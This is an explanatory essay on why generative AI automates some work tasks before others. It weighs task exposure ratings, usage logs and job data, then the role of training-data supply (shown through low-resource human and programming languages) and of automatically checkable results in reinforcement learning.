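# Which Tasks Generative AI Automates First, and Why

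## What it means for a task to be automated first

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images, code or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT (released in November 2022), Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Each relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of existing text. By early 2026, 43% of US workers and 36% of UK workers reported using generative AI at work, according to survey figures cited in *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026).

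Workers who use generative AI use it for some parts of their jobs and not for others. Economists have been trying to explain why some work passes to AI early and some late. Older theories of automation gave a fairly clear answer, but that answer has not fit generative AI well. Comparing the theories takes some care, because "automated" and "first" each have several meanings in this debate.

### One job, many tasks

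Economists who study technology mostly look at tasks and treat an occupation as a bundle of them. A new tool rarely does everything in a job. It changes the cost or speed of particular activities, and the effects on the job follow from those changes.

A market research analyst works out who might buy a product and at what price. The standard breakdown of the job comes from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that splits 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. VAView's *Market Research Analysts and Marketing Specialists* lists the analyst's tasks as collecting data on customers' habits, writing up findings with charts, measuring customer satisfaction, forecasting sales trends, judging whether an advertising campaign worked, researching consumer opinion with statisticians and other specialists, and attending staff conferences. A chatbot can draft the written findings from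 a table of results in under a minute, and it can fit a trend if someone supplies the sales figures. That does not mean it can persuade a sceptical sales director at a staff conference. Asking whether AI can do each task is therefore often more useful than asking whether it can do market research as a whole.

*Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2003 paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. That paper found that American work shifted away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, overwhelmingly within occupations, so counting only job titles would have missed most of the change.

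Anyone who splits a job into tasks must decide how much each task counts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that, by the usual weighting, AI could substantially speed up 44% of a massage therapist's tasks. They estimate that these tasks, such as writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere, fill only 16% of a therapist's working hours. The job therefore looks more vulnerable under the usual weighting than when tasks are weighted by time.

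Four terms describe how AI might affect a task. Automation means that AI does the task and no person does it or edits the result, as when an analyst's firm has software that turns each week's figures into a report and sends it to clients unread. Augmentation means that a person still does the task but AI does part of it, as when the analyst asks for a draft, checks the numbers and rewrites the conclusion. Exposure is a rating of how far AI could do or speed up the task, even if nobody uses it that way. Adoption is the actual use of AI for the task at work, which can be widespread without any automation.

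### Four events, four dates

Someone who says that AI automated a task "first" could have any of these events in mind:

1. A model becomes able to do the task.
2. People start using a model for the task at work.
3. Employers stop paying people to do the task.
4. The number of jobs built around the task falls.

A model's ability to do a task, its use for that task, and employers no longer paying people to do it can come years apart. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, gives the example of the O\*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies". In 2023, raters judged that an LLM alone could at least halve the time this task takes. Massenkoff and McCrory think the rating was right, but they had not seen Claude do the task in usage records running into 2025. They list general obstacles to adoption,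 such as legal limits, the need for particular software, and steps where a person must verify the result. Pharmacies may also use another company's model, which Anthropic would not see. If the raters were right, the capability existed at least two years before any use that could appear in these records, and the records show no reason for employers to have stopped paying people to do the task.

The gap is also wide across whole fields. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that an LLM could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, and that Claude's users covered 33% of all tasks in those occupations.

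Automating a task also does not have to reduce employment in the occupation. *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of bank tellers. Cash machines took over early a core part of their work, the handling of deposits and withdrawals. The number of tellers then rose, contrary to expectations, because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and tellers spent their time on customer relationships.

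### Rating what AI could do

Researchers assess a task's progress toward automation in three main ways. The oldest is to ask someone to rate the task. Earlier attempts, including Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's much-cited forecast, scored occupations for computerisation in general. Most current work uses the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at OpenAI.

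"GPTs are GPTs" (Eloundou et al., 2023) rates each O\*NET task by whether access to an LLM would cut the time a person needs by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever received the result would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. A task is labeled E1 if a chatbot alone would save that much time, E2 if that would take additional software built around the LLM, and E0 if neither would. An occupation's main score, β, is the share of its tasks labeled E1 plus half the share labeled E2. E2 tasks get half weight because the software requires extra investment. Tasks that O\*NET marks as core to the occupation count double.

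About 15% of all US tasks were rated E1. The share more than tripled, to between 47% and 56%, when E2 tasks were included, but these depend on software that in many cases nobody had yet built.

The results depend a good deal on who rates the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues labelled many items themselves and hired annotators who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They concede that these annotators knew LLMs better than they knew the occupations, and that good labels would need people who do the work. GPT-4 rated the tasks separately and, under the β weighting, agreed with the humans about two-thirds of the time. Henseke and colleagues later gave nine LLMs the same rubric and the same British survey tasks, and the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. The ranking of jobs varied much less, with correlations between any two raters of 0.74 to 0.92.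 This offers some reassurance about the order of automation, though the comparison would not reveal a bias that all nine models share.

Exposure ratings measure what AI is capable of, not later stages such as adoption or job loss. They are also an imprecise measure of whether AI can automate a task, because a tool that halves a person's time on a task has not automated it, and Eloundou and colleagues do not separate the two cases. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes official job projections, now sorts occupations into four exposure groups using three sets of ratings and two sets of usage data. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment or wages, or estimate adoption or worker replacement. It adds that the ratings describe AI as it stood in mid-2023 or earlier, when models were very weak by 2026 standards.

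### Watching what people do with it

AI companies have a different kind of evidence, the conversations themselves. Tomlinson and colleagues took about 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They used an LLM to match each one to O\*NET's list of 332 general work activities twice, once for what the user was trying to achieve and once for what the AI did. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. Typically, the person wanted to get something done and the chatbot explained, taught or advised.

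From these matches they computed a score for each occupation, counting only activities that make up at least 0.05% of use. For each of these activities, they multiplied together the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the request, the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and the activity's weight in the occupation. They then added up the results. The scores correlate at 0.73 with the 2023 ratings, which suggests that the raters were broadly right.

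Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, takes a similar approach but matches conversations to occupation-specific tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory build on it with a measure they call "observed exposure", though it is closer to a measure of adoption. It counts only tasks that the 2023 raters thought feasible and that turn up often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gives automated use full weight and augmenting use half. Euronews (2026) reports scores of 74.5% for computer programmers and 64.8% for market research analysts and marketing specialists.

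Usage logs are useful because they record behaviour, but they only cover what happens in the chat. A conversation about pricing strategy counts towards an analyst's tasks even if a student typed it. Anthropic also classes a conversation as automated when the user gives Claude little input, including when the user asks for an edit and then for a more casual version. The conversation would still count as automated if the user rewrote the result afterwards.

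The result also depends on which usage log is used. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that automation made up about half of the use of the Claude website, but 77% of the use by businesses that connect their own software directly to the model. AI companies that publish such figures see only their own customers, and they sell the products whose use they are measuring.

Surveys fill some of the gap but have their own problems. When Anthropic (2026) asked users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, their estimates were well above those implied by the logs for their occupations. But about 30% of the respondents worked in computing and mathematics, fields that employ 4% of American workers.

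### Counting jobs

Only employment records bear directly on whether jobs shrink. Researchers use household surveys, payroll company files and job advertisement databases to compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones before and after ChatGPT appeared. These records list occupations, not tasks, so there is hardly any trace when an employer stops paying for one task within a job that survives. Even when a workforce shrinks, the only sign may be that employers advertise fewer vacancies. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft study, managers and workers interviewed at 58 companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

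Establishing cause is harder. Henseke and colleagues found that British job advertisements fell in the more exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of the nine LLMs rated exposure. The fall disappeared once they controlled for how easily people can do each job from home. Exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, and much besides AI affected desk jobs after 2022.

The measures can disagree widely, as they do for market research analysts. Their observed exposure is among the highest of any occupation, yet WorldatWork's page on the occupation gives a projected US employment of 1,004,700 in 2034, 7% more than in 2024. This projection may prove wrong. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the government's past forecasts have predicted little better than extending the existing trend would have.

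### The rule that machines take routine work

The rule that computers take over routine tasks, which many people carried into the AI era, also comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane's 2003 paper. A task is routine in this sense if someone can write it down as a set of explicit rules, whether or not it is dull. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) turns this definition into a test: "Could you write a complete procedure manual?" Record-keeping and repetitive assembly pass, while legal writing and driving a truck through traffic fail. Office work and manual work therefore both include routine and non-routine tasks.

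Conventional software could do only what a programmer could spell out step by step. People know a great deal that they cannot put into words, which economists call tacit knowledge. An experienced analyst, for example, can tell a clear paragraph from a muddled one but would struggle to list the criteria. Tasks that depended on such knowledge stayed with people because nobody could write the program.

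With an LLM, nobody has to write the rules. During training, the model processes many examples, and its internal numbers are adjusted until its predictions match them. If the examples contain the pattern that makes a paragraph clear, the model can learn it without anyone having described it. A task can therefore be automated even if nobody has written a procedure for it.

The evidence fits this, with some qualifications. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations relying on writing and programming had higher exposure, and that exposure fell as manual routineness rose. The manual result is weak support, because a text model would do badly at assembly however simple the rules. Henseke and colleagues found exposure concentrated in high-skill cognitive work, the reverse of earlier waves of automation. But Tomlinson and colleagues found almost no relation between an occupation's score and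 its pay (a correlation of 0.13). And data entry keyers, whose work is about as rule-bound as office work gets, rank third on Anthropic's list of the most exposed occupations, at 67%. Some routine work is automated early, as is some work that no set of instructions could describe. Routineness alone therefore no longer predicts well which tasks are automated first.

Three other predictors might do better. The first is data availability. AI takes over a task sooner when developers can obtain many recorded examples of people doing it well. The second is bounded reasoning, a working label for the idea that AI takes over a task sooner when the request supplies everything needed, few steps depend on one another, and it is easy to tell when the work is finished. The third is the task's place in the value chain, the ordered steps from a request to a delivered product. AI takes over a task sooner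 when it can also do the neighbouring steps, so that a person needs to check only the final result.

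## How the supply of training data decides what a model can do

Of the three predictors, data availability follows most directly from how developers build the models. But the existing data for a task doesn't fully determine how well a model does it, because examples of one task can improve a model at another, and developers can pay people to produce new examples.

### How examples become ability

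Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large, general collection of text and code. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes an error score called the loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that produce its predictions, to slightly reduce the loss on that passage. The software repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

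A language model learns many tasks together during pretraining, even though nobody sorts the text by task, because learning them helps it predict the text. It predicts the next line of a Python program better if it has learned Python's grammar, and the next reply on a support forum better if it has learned what usually fixes a jammed printer. It learns most about work that people have often done in writing and posted online. Image generators learn in a similar way from captioned pictures. In the most common method, the software adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide.

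The developer next fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a much smaller collection that shows one kind of work. A company that wants a support chatbot can use transcripts of past calls to train the model to predict the agent's reply from what the customer said, so that its replies better fit the company's products, rules and manner. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, count call transcripts, a law firm's past cases and a hedge fund's investment process as data of this kind. Developers of general chatbots also fine-tune on requests paired with good responses, because a model that has only been pretrained just continues the text it receives.

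### One task, many languages

Tasks with plenty of training data also differ from tasks with little data in other ways. Advertising copy has left more digital traces than roofing, for example, but roofing also requires physical work. Comparing languages comes close to isolating the effect of data, because a researcher can ask the same question in English, which dominates the web, and in Lao or Zulu, which have far less digital text. Researchers call English a high-resource language and Lao and Zulu low-resource languages.

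Small models do much worse in languages with less training data. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same school mathematics problems in English and in 12 Southeast Asian languages. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved 93.2% of the problems in English, an average of 78.3% in Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino, and 36.2% in eight languages with less data, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a similar decline for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. On a test where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy was 98.6% in the languages with the most data, then 96.8%, 86.6% and 66.7% in groups with progressively less.

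The strongest commercial models do nearly as well at mathematics in low-resource languages as in English. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% in English and 96.4% in the low-resource languages. Its score fell further on questions about a passage, from 87.9 to 81.7, and its translations from English were clearly worse into the low-resource languages (an error score of 3.5, against 2.4 for the high-resource ones). Han and colleagues also found that models generally reasoned better when told to work through the problem in English, whatever the problem's language. So a model can apply mathematics learned from English text to problems in Lao, but it has to learn Lao vocabulary and grammar mostly from Lao text.

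In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on a quality scale when translating through high-resource languages and 75.4 through African and South American ones. The next-best model on that second group scored 43.7. A task list such as O\*NET would count all of this as translation, even though models are more capable at a German translator's work than at a Zulu translator's.

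Results in medicine are similar. For *HealMed* (2026), physicians and other medical experts checked and corrected translations of the same 1,000 questions into eight languages. On the multiple-choice and logic questions, 14 models scored on average 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The five proprietary models lost much less, with average gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 points between higher-resource and lower-resource languages.

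Some of these gaps come from the tests themselves. In *HealMed*, correcting the machine translations changed scores by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. That is too little to explain the drop in Zulu, but about as large as the whole gap for the proprietary models. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower in French than in English, although French text is plentiful, and attributes skewed results of this kind to translation errors and scoring details.

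da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, tried to isolate the effect by changing only the language of the passage. The question stayed the same and the model always answered in English. Scores were about 17% lower than with an English passage, and the loss tended to be larger in languages with fewer digital resources. But Portuguese, their high-resource comparison, showed most of the same loss, and Swahili lost less than Portuguese. The scoring counted words shared with an English reference answer, which probably favours a model that has just processed the English wording. With the best current models, then, the penalty for too little data in reading comprehension looks real but small. It is much larger when the model has to produce the language, and for cheaper models it can be large everywhere.

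### Common and rare programming languages

Programming languages allow a tighter comparison, because researchers can run the code to see whether it works. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard programming problems into nine languages. They estimated how much data each language had by counting its public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. The table gives the share of problems that two OpenAI models solved at the first attempt.

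| Language | Public GitHub repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% |

In the middle of the table, scores don't closely follow the amount of training data. Haskell has less than a hundredth of Java's repositories, yet o3-mini did almost as well in Haskell as in Java. GPT-4o did better in Lua than in R, and Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's resemblance to Python may help. The link is clearer at the bottom of the table. Gleam and MoonBit only had stable releases in 2024, after the training data for both models ended, so that data contained almost no code in either language. Most of the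 models' failures in these two languages were grammar errors, which were rare in most of the others. The models could often have solved the problem but could not write the solution in valid Gleam.

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to make up for the missing training data. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's pass rate on an easier set of Gleam problems from 7.6% to 15.5%, but hardly changed it on the hard ones. Further pretraining open models on code from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories worked better, raising pass rates on the hard problems from about zero to around 15%. Adding back the instruction-following that the chat version of the same model had learned raised the rate above 25%. That is far below the pass rate for Python, but the amount of added code was tiny.

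Models newer than GPT-4o and o3-mini still do poorly in rare programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 80 short problems. The top models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in five very rare languages, which enthusiasts invented as jokes or puzzles. Scarce training data may not explain the whole gap, because the inventors made these languages awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, and people struggle with it too.

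*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gave models a workspace where they could edit files and run code as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. In Brainfuck, it mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, and when the researchers banned this, it solved only 29 of the 80 problems, down from 79. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved about a quarter of the problems across the four languages even with the tools.

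Scarce data is therefore less of an obstacle when a model can turn the task into one it has plenty of data for, and when a machine can check whether the result works. Python served as the intermediate language here, as English does for mathematics in Lao. Developers use the same method during training. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of the rare programming language Pharo, describes earlier work that translated Python code into rare languages and fine-tuned models on the result, with significant gains. Translations into Zulu, however, can't be checked in the same way, because Zulu has no interpreter to report errors.

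### A model in which data sets the order

These experiments concern what a model can do. Farboodi and colleagues, three economists at MIT, ask when firms would actually hand a task over, and they answer with a mathematical model of the whole economy. People (labour) or machines (capital, which here includes AI and the computers it runs on) can do each task:

output of a task = ψL × labour + ψK × capital

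Here ψL is how much a unit of labour produces, and it is the same in every task. ψK is how much a unit of capital produces, and it depends on data:

ψK = f × (effective data)^η

The exponent η (eta) lies between 0 and 1, so extra data always helps, but by less and less. The factor f is how much productivity a given amount of data yields, and it varies by task. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that f might be low for long procedures that rarely give feedback on success, and higher where people can easily verify the result.

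Firms use AI or workers, whichever costs less per unit of output. If r is the price of using a unit of capital, w is the wage, and ψK and ψL are the output per unit of capital and labor, AI takes over a task when r/ψK is at most w/ψL. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and produces one unit an hour in either of two tasks, and an hour of AI computing costs $10. In the first task, AI produces 0.2 units an hour at $50 a unit, so people keep the work. The second task is the same except that it has 100 times as much data. If AI's productivity grows with data raised to the power η, and η is 0.25, AI is 100^0.25, or about 3.2, times as productive there. It produces 0.63 units an hour at about $16 a unit, so the firm switches to AI even though the worker is faster. If computing then fell to $5 an hour, the first task would cost $25 a unit and go to AI as well. Cheaper computing lets AI take over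 more tasks, and the amount of data for each task determines which ones.

The formula borrows from research on scaling, which finds that a model's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of data when computing power is not the limit. Farboodi and colleagues then assume that productivity is the inverse of the loss, perhaps raised to some power, and they flag this as a substantial assumption. They use 0.2 for η in their simulations, and the example above uses 0.25 for convenience. Neither value is an estimate from real workplaces. To double AI's productivity, a task needs 16 times the data if η is 0.25 and 32 times if η is 0.2.

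The coding results suggest a more abrupt start than this curve allows. Racket has about a thousandth as many repositories as Python, and GPT-4o's pass rate in Racket was a bit under half its rate in Python. Gleam has about an eighth as many repositories as Racket, and GPT-4o's pass rate there was close to zero. Pass rates don't measure productivity, and GPT-4o had seen even less Gleam than the repository count implies, but the pattern looks like a threshold. Farboodi and colleagues mention a variant in which AI produces nothing until the data passes a minimum amount, and that version seems more realistic.

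The model also assumes, rather than derives, that data-rich tasks are automated first, because it orders tasks so that both f and the starting stock of data fall from one task to the next. It leaves out augmentation, since each task is done entirely by people or entirely by machines. But it does explain what happens next, because it treats data as a by-product of work. Each unit of output adds a unit of data about that task, whether a person or a machine produced it, and the data never wears out, so workers help train their replacements by doing their jobs.

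Whether AI eventually does almost every task depends on σ (sigma), which measures how readily the economy substitutes one task's output for another's. If σ is no greater than 1/η (4 when η is 0.25), the economy keeps performing data-poor tasks too, because a cheap advertisement is of limited use without the market research behind it. Data on those tasks accumulates, and in the long run AI does almost everything and wages level off. If σ is greater than 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, buyers shift towards the cheaper output of data-rich tasks. Capital follows, those tasks generate still more data, people keep doing some of the other tasks permanently, and wages keep rising.

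Spillovers between tasks change this result. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, a task's effective data includes a weighted share of the data from every other task, as when practice at coding improves general reasoning. If some chain of spillovers connects every task to every other, all tasks are eventually automated whatever the value of σ, though some may be automated late. When a core of tasks such as software shares much data internally but little with the rest of the economy, capital earns more by staying in the core, and stronger links inside the core can delay automation elsewhere.

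With a fixed amount of capital and no spillovers, the last tasks are automated slowly. The share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. If η is 0.25, the exponent is −1/3, so the elapsed time has to grow eightfold for the share to halve. If people still did 10% of tasks in year 10 of this phase, they would do about 5% in year 80. Automation can be quick before then, and in one simulation it slowed only after about 95% of tasks had been automated. The slow finish also depends heavily on capital being fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate in a simplified version where all tasks are alike, full automation arrived in finite time, along with explosive growth. AI companies are adding computing capacity very fast, so a slow finish is not a safe forecast.

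### Is data enough to predict the order?

A simple way to test whether data predicts automation is to score every task for data abundance and see which ones AI takes over. Schaal (2025) did the scoring in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*. He had three LLMs (o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four equally weighted factors, taken from a 2024 essay by Ege Erdil. The first is data abundance. The second is how much performance varies between trained professionals, on the theory that evolution has not perfected skills at which people differ widely. The other two are how little tacit knowledge the task needs, and how little it benefits from the human brain's efficiency at skills such as touch and movement.

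Schaal wanted an exposure index that would not go out of date as models improved, so his prompt told the LLMs to judge what a task fundamentally requires and to ignore current technical limits. The most exposed occupations were online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians. The least exposed were riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, repairers of furnace linings and similar heat-resistant materials, and oil-field labourers. The scores correlate at 0.72 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

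That correlation is weaker evidence than Schaal suggests, because both indices come from reading one-line task descriptions and may share the same mistakes. The prompt may also have steered the scores. It gave debugging software as its example of abundant data and adjusting machinery by feel as its example of scarce data, which comes close to telling the models how to score office work and manual work. Schaal acknowledges this possibility. He also reports that Gemini successfully scored only about 60% of the tasks and rated many kinds of "technician" jobs as highly exposed, which he thinks is probably an error for pharmacy technicians. No human raters checked the scores, and Schaal did not compare them with any record of jobs or tasks that AI had replaced.

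The index is also a poor test of the effect of data because it averages data with three other factors. One of them tends to offset the effect of data, since tasks with plenty of data tend to need more tacit knowledge. The index shows that desk work is more exposed than outdoor work according to both a group of plausible theories and a group of LLMs, but it cannot show that data is the reason.

*Why AI is replacing some jobs faster than others*, an August 2025 World Economic Forum essay, goes much further. It calls the belief that a task's complexity sets the pace of AI adoption "completely wrong" and attributes the differences in pace to data. Its main example is that AI learned to code before it learned to drive, though people find coding harder, because programmers had put so many examples online. The essay suggests that adoption "could" reach 60–70% in data-rich industries, while data-poor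 ones "might struggle" to reach 25%. These figures aren't usable as evidence, because the essay gives no source for them and it is unclear whether adoption means a share of firms, workers or tasks.

The supply of training data only partly decides what a model can do. In the experiments on programming languages, complexity mattered even when the supply of data stayed the same. GPT-4o solved 91% of an easier set of problems in Python and 78% of the hard set. In Racket, where it had less training data, its score fell further, from 60% to 32%. Sharma and Chopra found a starker version of this pattern. In the rare languages, models without tools solved only problems from the easiest of four levels, while in Python the top models solved every problem at every level.

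For short, self-contained problems in a data-rich field, then, complexity now makes almost no difference to how well the best models perform, and the World Economic Forum's view is fair. But these problems all have a complete description and a short answer, so they provide little evidence about work that takes a person several days. The comparison with driving also accounts for data but not for a programmer's ability to test code easily and throw it away if it fails.

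### Data that is private, recorded or bought

Many kinds of work leave detailed records that AI companies can't get. In surgery, for example, the World Economic Forum essay reports that less than 10% of datasets are public. American privacy law restricts the sharing of patient records, which are scattered among hospitals, clinics and insurers. Student records have similar protection. The construction industry, by contrast, keeps few digital records.

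Whether the data for a task are private or were never recorded affects how soon it can be automated. A hospital group or an insurer that holds private records can fine-tune a model on them, or let a supplier do so under contract, and automate a task that general chatbots do badly. Companies that write software in their own programming language, for which public tools offer little support, can do the same. Giagnorio and colleagues had such companies in mind, and their method of retraining an open model on a few hundred or a few thousand repositories is meant to be cheap enough for one company to use. Tasks like these may be automated inside a few large organisations with long records well before they are automated elsewhere. Construction firms would have to start recording data before they could do any of this.

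Some employers have started collecting training data from their staff's work. According to the World Economic Forum, hospitals are installing video cameras throughout operating rooms. The stated purpose is to train surgical AI, but the cameras also put staff under constant surveillance. Farboodi and colleagues cite press reports that attempts to collect data in workplaces are growing, and that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals in all fields doing their daily work on their devices.

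AI companies also buy training examples. Farboodi and colleagues describe new firms that hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to label data, and others that build simulated workplaces, with an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser, where an AI system can practise a whole office job. They regard this spending as a way past a "cold start", in which someone has to pay for the first examples because AI cannot yet do the task. Once it can, ordinary use should generate the rest.

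Data availability is only partly independent as a predictor of which tasks AI automates, because developers pay for training examples where they expect automation to earn the money back. Expensive work that many people do should therefore attract the most spending. Sharma and Chopra use the same reasoning when they argue that nobody would pay to train a model on the programming language Brainfuck, since the skill has no commercial value. If researchers later find that AI took over the tasks with the most data, part of the explanation may be that companies had already chosen those tasks and bought the data for them.

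A recording of work also may not show whether the work was done well. A call transcript contains what the agent told the customer, but it usually does not show whether the problem came back the next day. A film of an operation shows the surgeon's hands but not the reasons for stopping or carrying on. Someone has to judge the recordings, and for difficult work that person has to be an expert, which is why firms are hiring lawyers and doctors. Judging costs far less where software can do it.

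## How checkable results let models learn by practice, and why software came early

When a program can check a model's work, developers don't need an expert to grade each example, or an example of every case. The model can try a task many times and learn from the attempts that succeed, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers used it to build the game-playing programs of the 2010s, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known language model that owed its skill at hard problems to this method. Reinforcement learning has advanced furthest in software, largely because programmers had already written many of the checks.

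### Attempt, check, reward, update

Reinforcement learning starts with a model that has already been through pretraining. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, an essay for general readers, describes a loop that comes down to four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes an attempt, including its working.
2. A program checks the result, for instance by running the code the model wrote.
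3. The check returns a number, the reward. Often this is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely and attempts like the failures become less likely.

In one common version, each attempt's reward is compared with the average for all attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model passes 4 of 16 attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below, and the update favours the passes. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally to learn by practice, which is one reason human examples still matter. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) of Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, expect developers to automate valuable occupations by first training models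 on recordings of professionals and then letting them practise (*How to fully automate software engineering*).

Once practice has started, the supply of data depends much less on existing human work, because every scored attempt is a new training example. The number of attempts depends mainly on how much computing power the developer can buy. In the economic model of Farboodi and colleagues, data about a task builds up as someone does the task for a living, but a checkable task can build up data before anyone has used AI for it. Practice on such a task can also take a model past the people it first learned from. Toner notes that predicting human text pulls a model towards human performance, whereas the Go program AlphaZero kept improving by playing itself long after it had passed the best players.

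Having one right answer doesn't make a task easy to check. In Toner's example, a chemist asks whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance, and finding the answer takes a laboratory. By contrast, many different poems can meet the same set of formal constraints, yet a program could check most such constraints instantly.

### Karpathy's claim

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, turned this into a general claim about automation in his blog post *Verifiability*, quoted by Simon Willison (2025). He argues that someone forecasting the effect of computers on jobs in the 1980s should have looked at specifiability, or whether a programmer could write down the procedure. This is close to the routine-task rule of Autor, Levy and Murnane. For AI, Karpathy thinks the most predictive feature is now verifiability, or how easily and reliably a machine can check the result.

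According to Karpathy, a model can practice a task only if it can start the task over, make a great many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically. Writing a function that sorts a list meets all three conditions, while negotiating a merger meets none, because it happens once, takes months and has no agreed score.

The post offers examples rather than measurements, and its main examples of fast progress, mathematics and code, are also rich in data. The experiments with rare programming languages come closer to separating the effect of checkable results from that of plentiful data, because GPT-5.4 overcame the shortage of data once it could run its programs. In those experiments, checking helped during use rather than training. Toner describes the same advantage at a larger scale. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, by trying each problem 1,024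 times and then choosing one answer to submit.

Karpathy has since qualified the claim. In a conversation in April 2026, he attributed models' uneven abilities to "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'" (Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He thinks there are many checkable tasks that AI companies have never trained on because they see little money in them. This makes checkability a weaker predictor of which tasks AI will automate first. Coding is checkable, but it is also lucrative and familiar to the people who build the models, and any one of these might have been enough to make it come early.

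### How old code becomes practice tasks

Programmers on GitHub usually propose changes to a project through pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept ("merge") or reject. Many pull requests respond to an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. A merged pull request that responds to an issue and includes tests is very nearly an exam question, because the issue describes the problem, the earlier code is the starting point, and the tests check the answer.

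Early attempts used only part of this. In *SWE-RL*, a Meta project, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected about 11 million pull requests and trained a model on a selection of them without running any tests. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the model's change matched the programmer's, or −1 if the format was wrong. The model made 512 attempts in each of 1,600 training steps, about 819,000 in total. Scoring this way took little computation, but a correct fix written differently would have scored badly.

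Running the tests requires rebuilding each project as it was on the day of the change. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model of that name, describes how many pull requests remain after this process.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All those collected from public GitHub | 102,000,000 | |
| Merged, changes fewer than 15 files, includes both code and tests, linked to an issue | 4,870,000 | 4.8% |
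| An AI agent can rebuild the project so that it runs | 2,080,000 | 43% |
| At least one test fails before the fix and passes after it | 745,452 | 36% |
| The grading works reliably in the training system | 265,617 | 36% |

In the last stage, Microsoft AI confirmed over several trials that an empty answer failed and the original fix passed, and it threw out tasks whose tests gave different results on different runs. About one pull request in 400 became a usable task. So even in software, which perhaps has the best public records of any field, most of the recorded work had no check that a machine could use.

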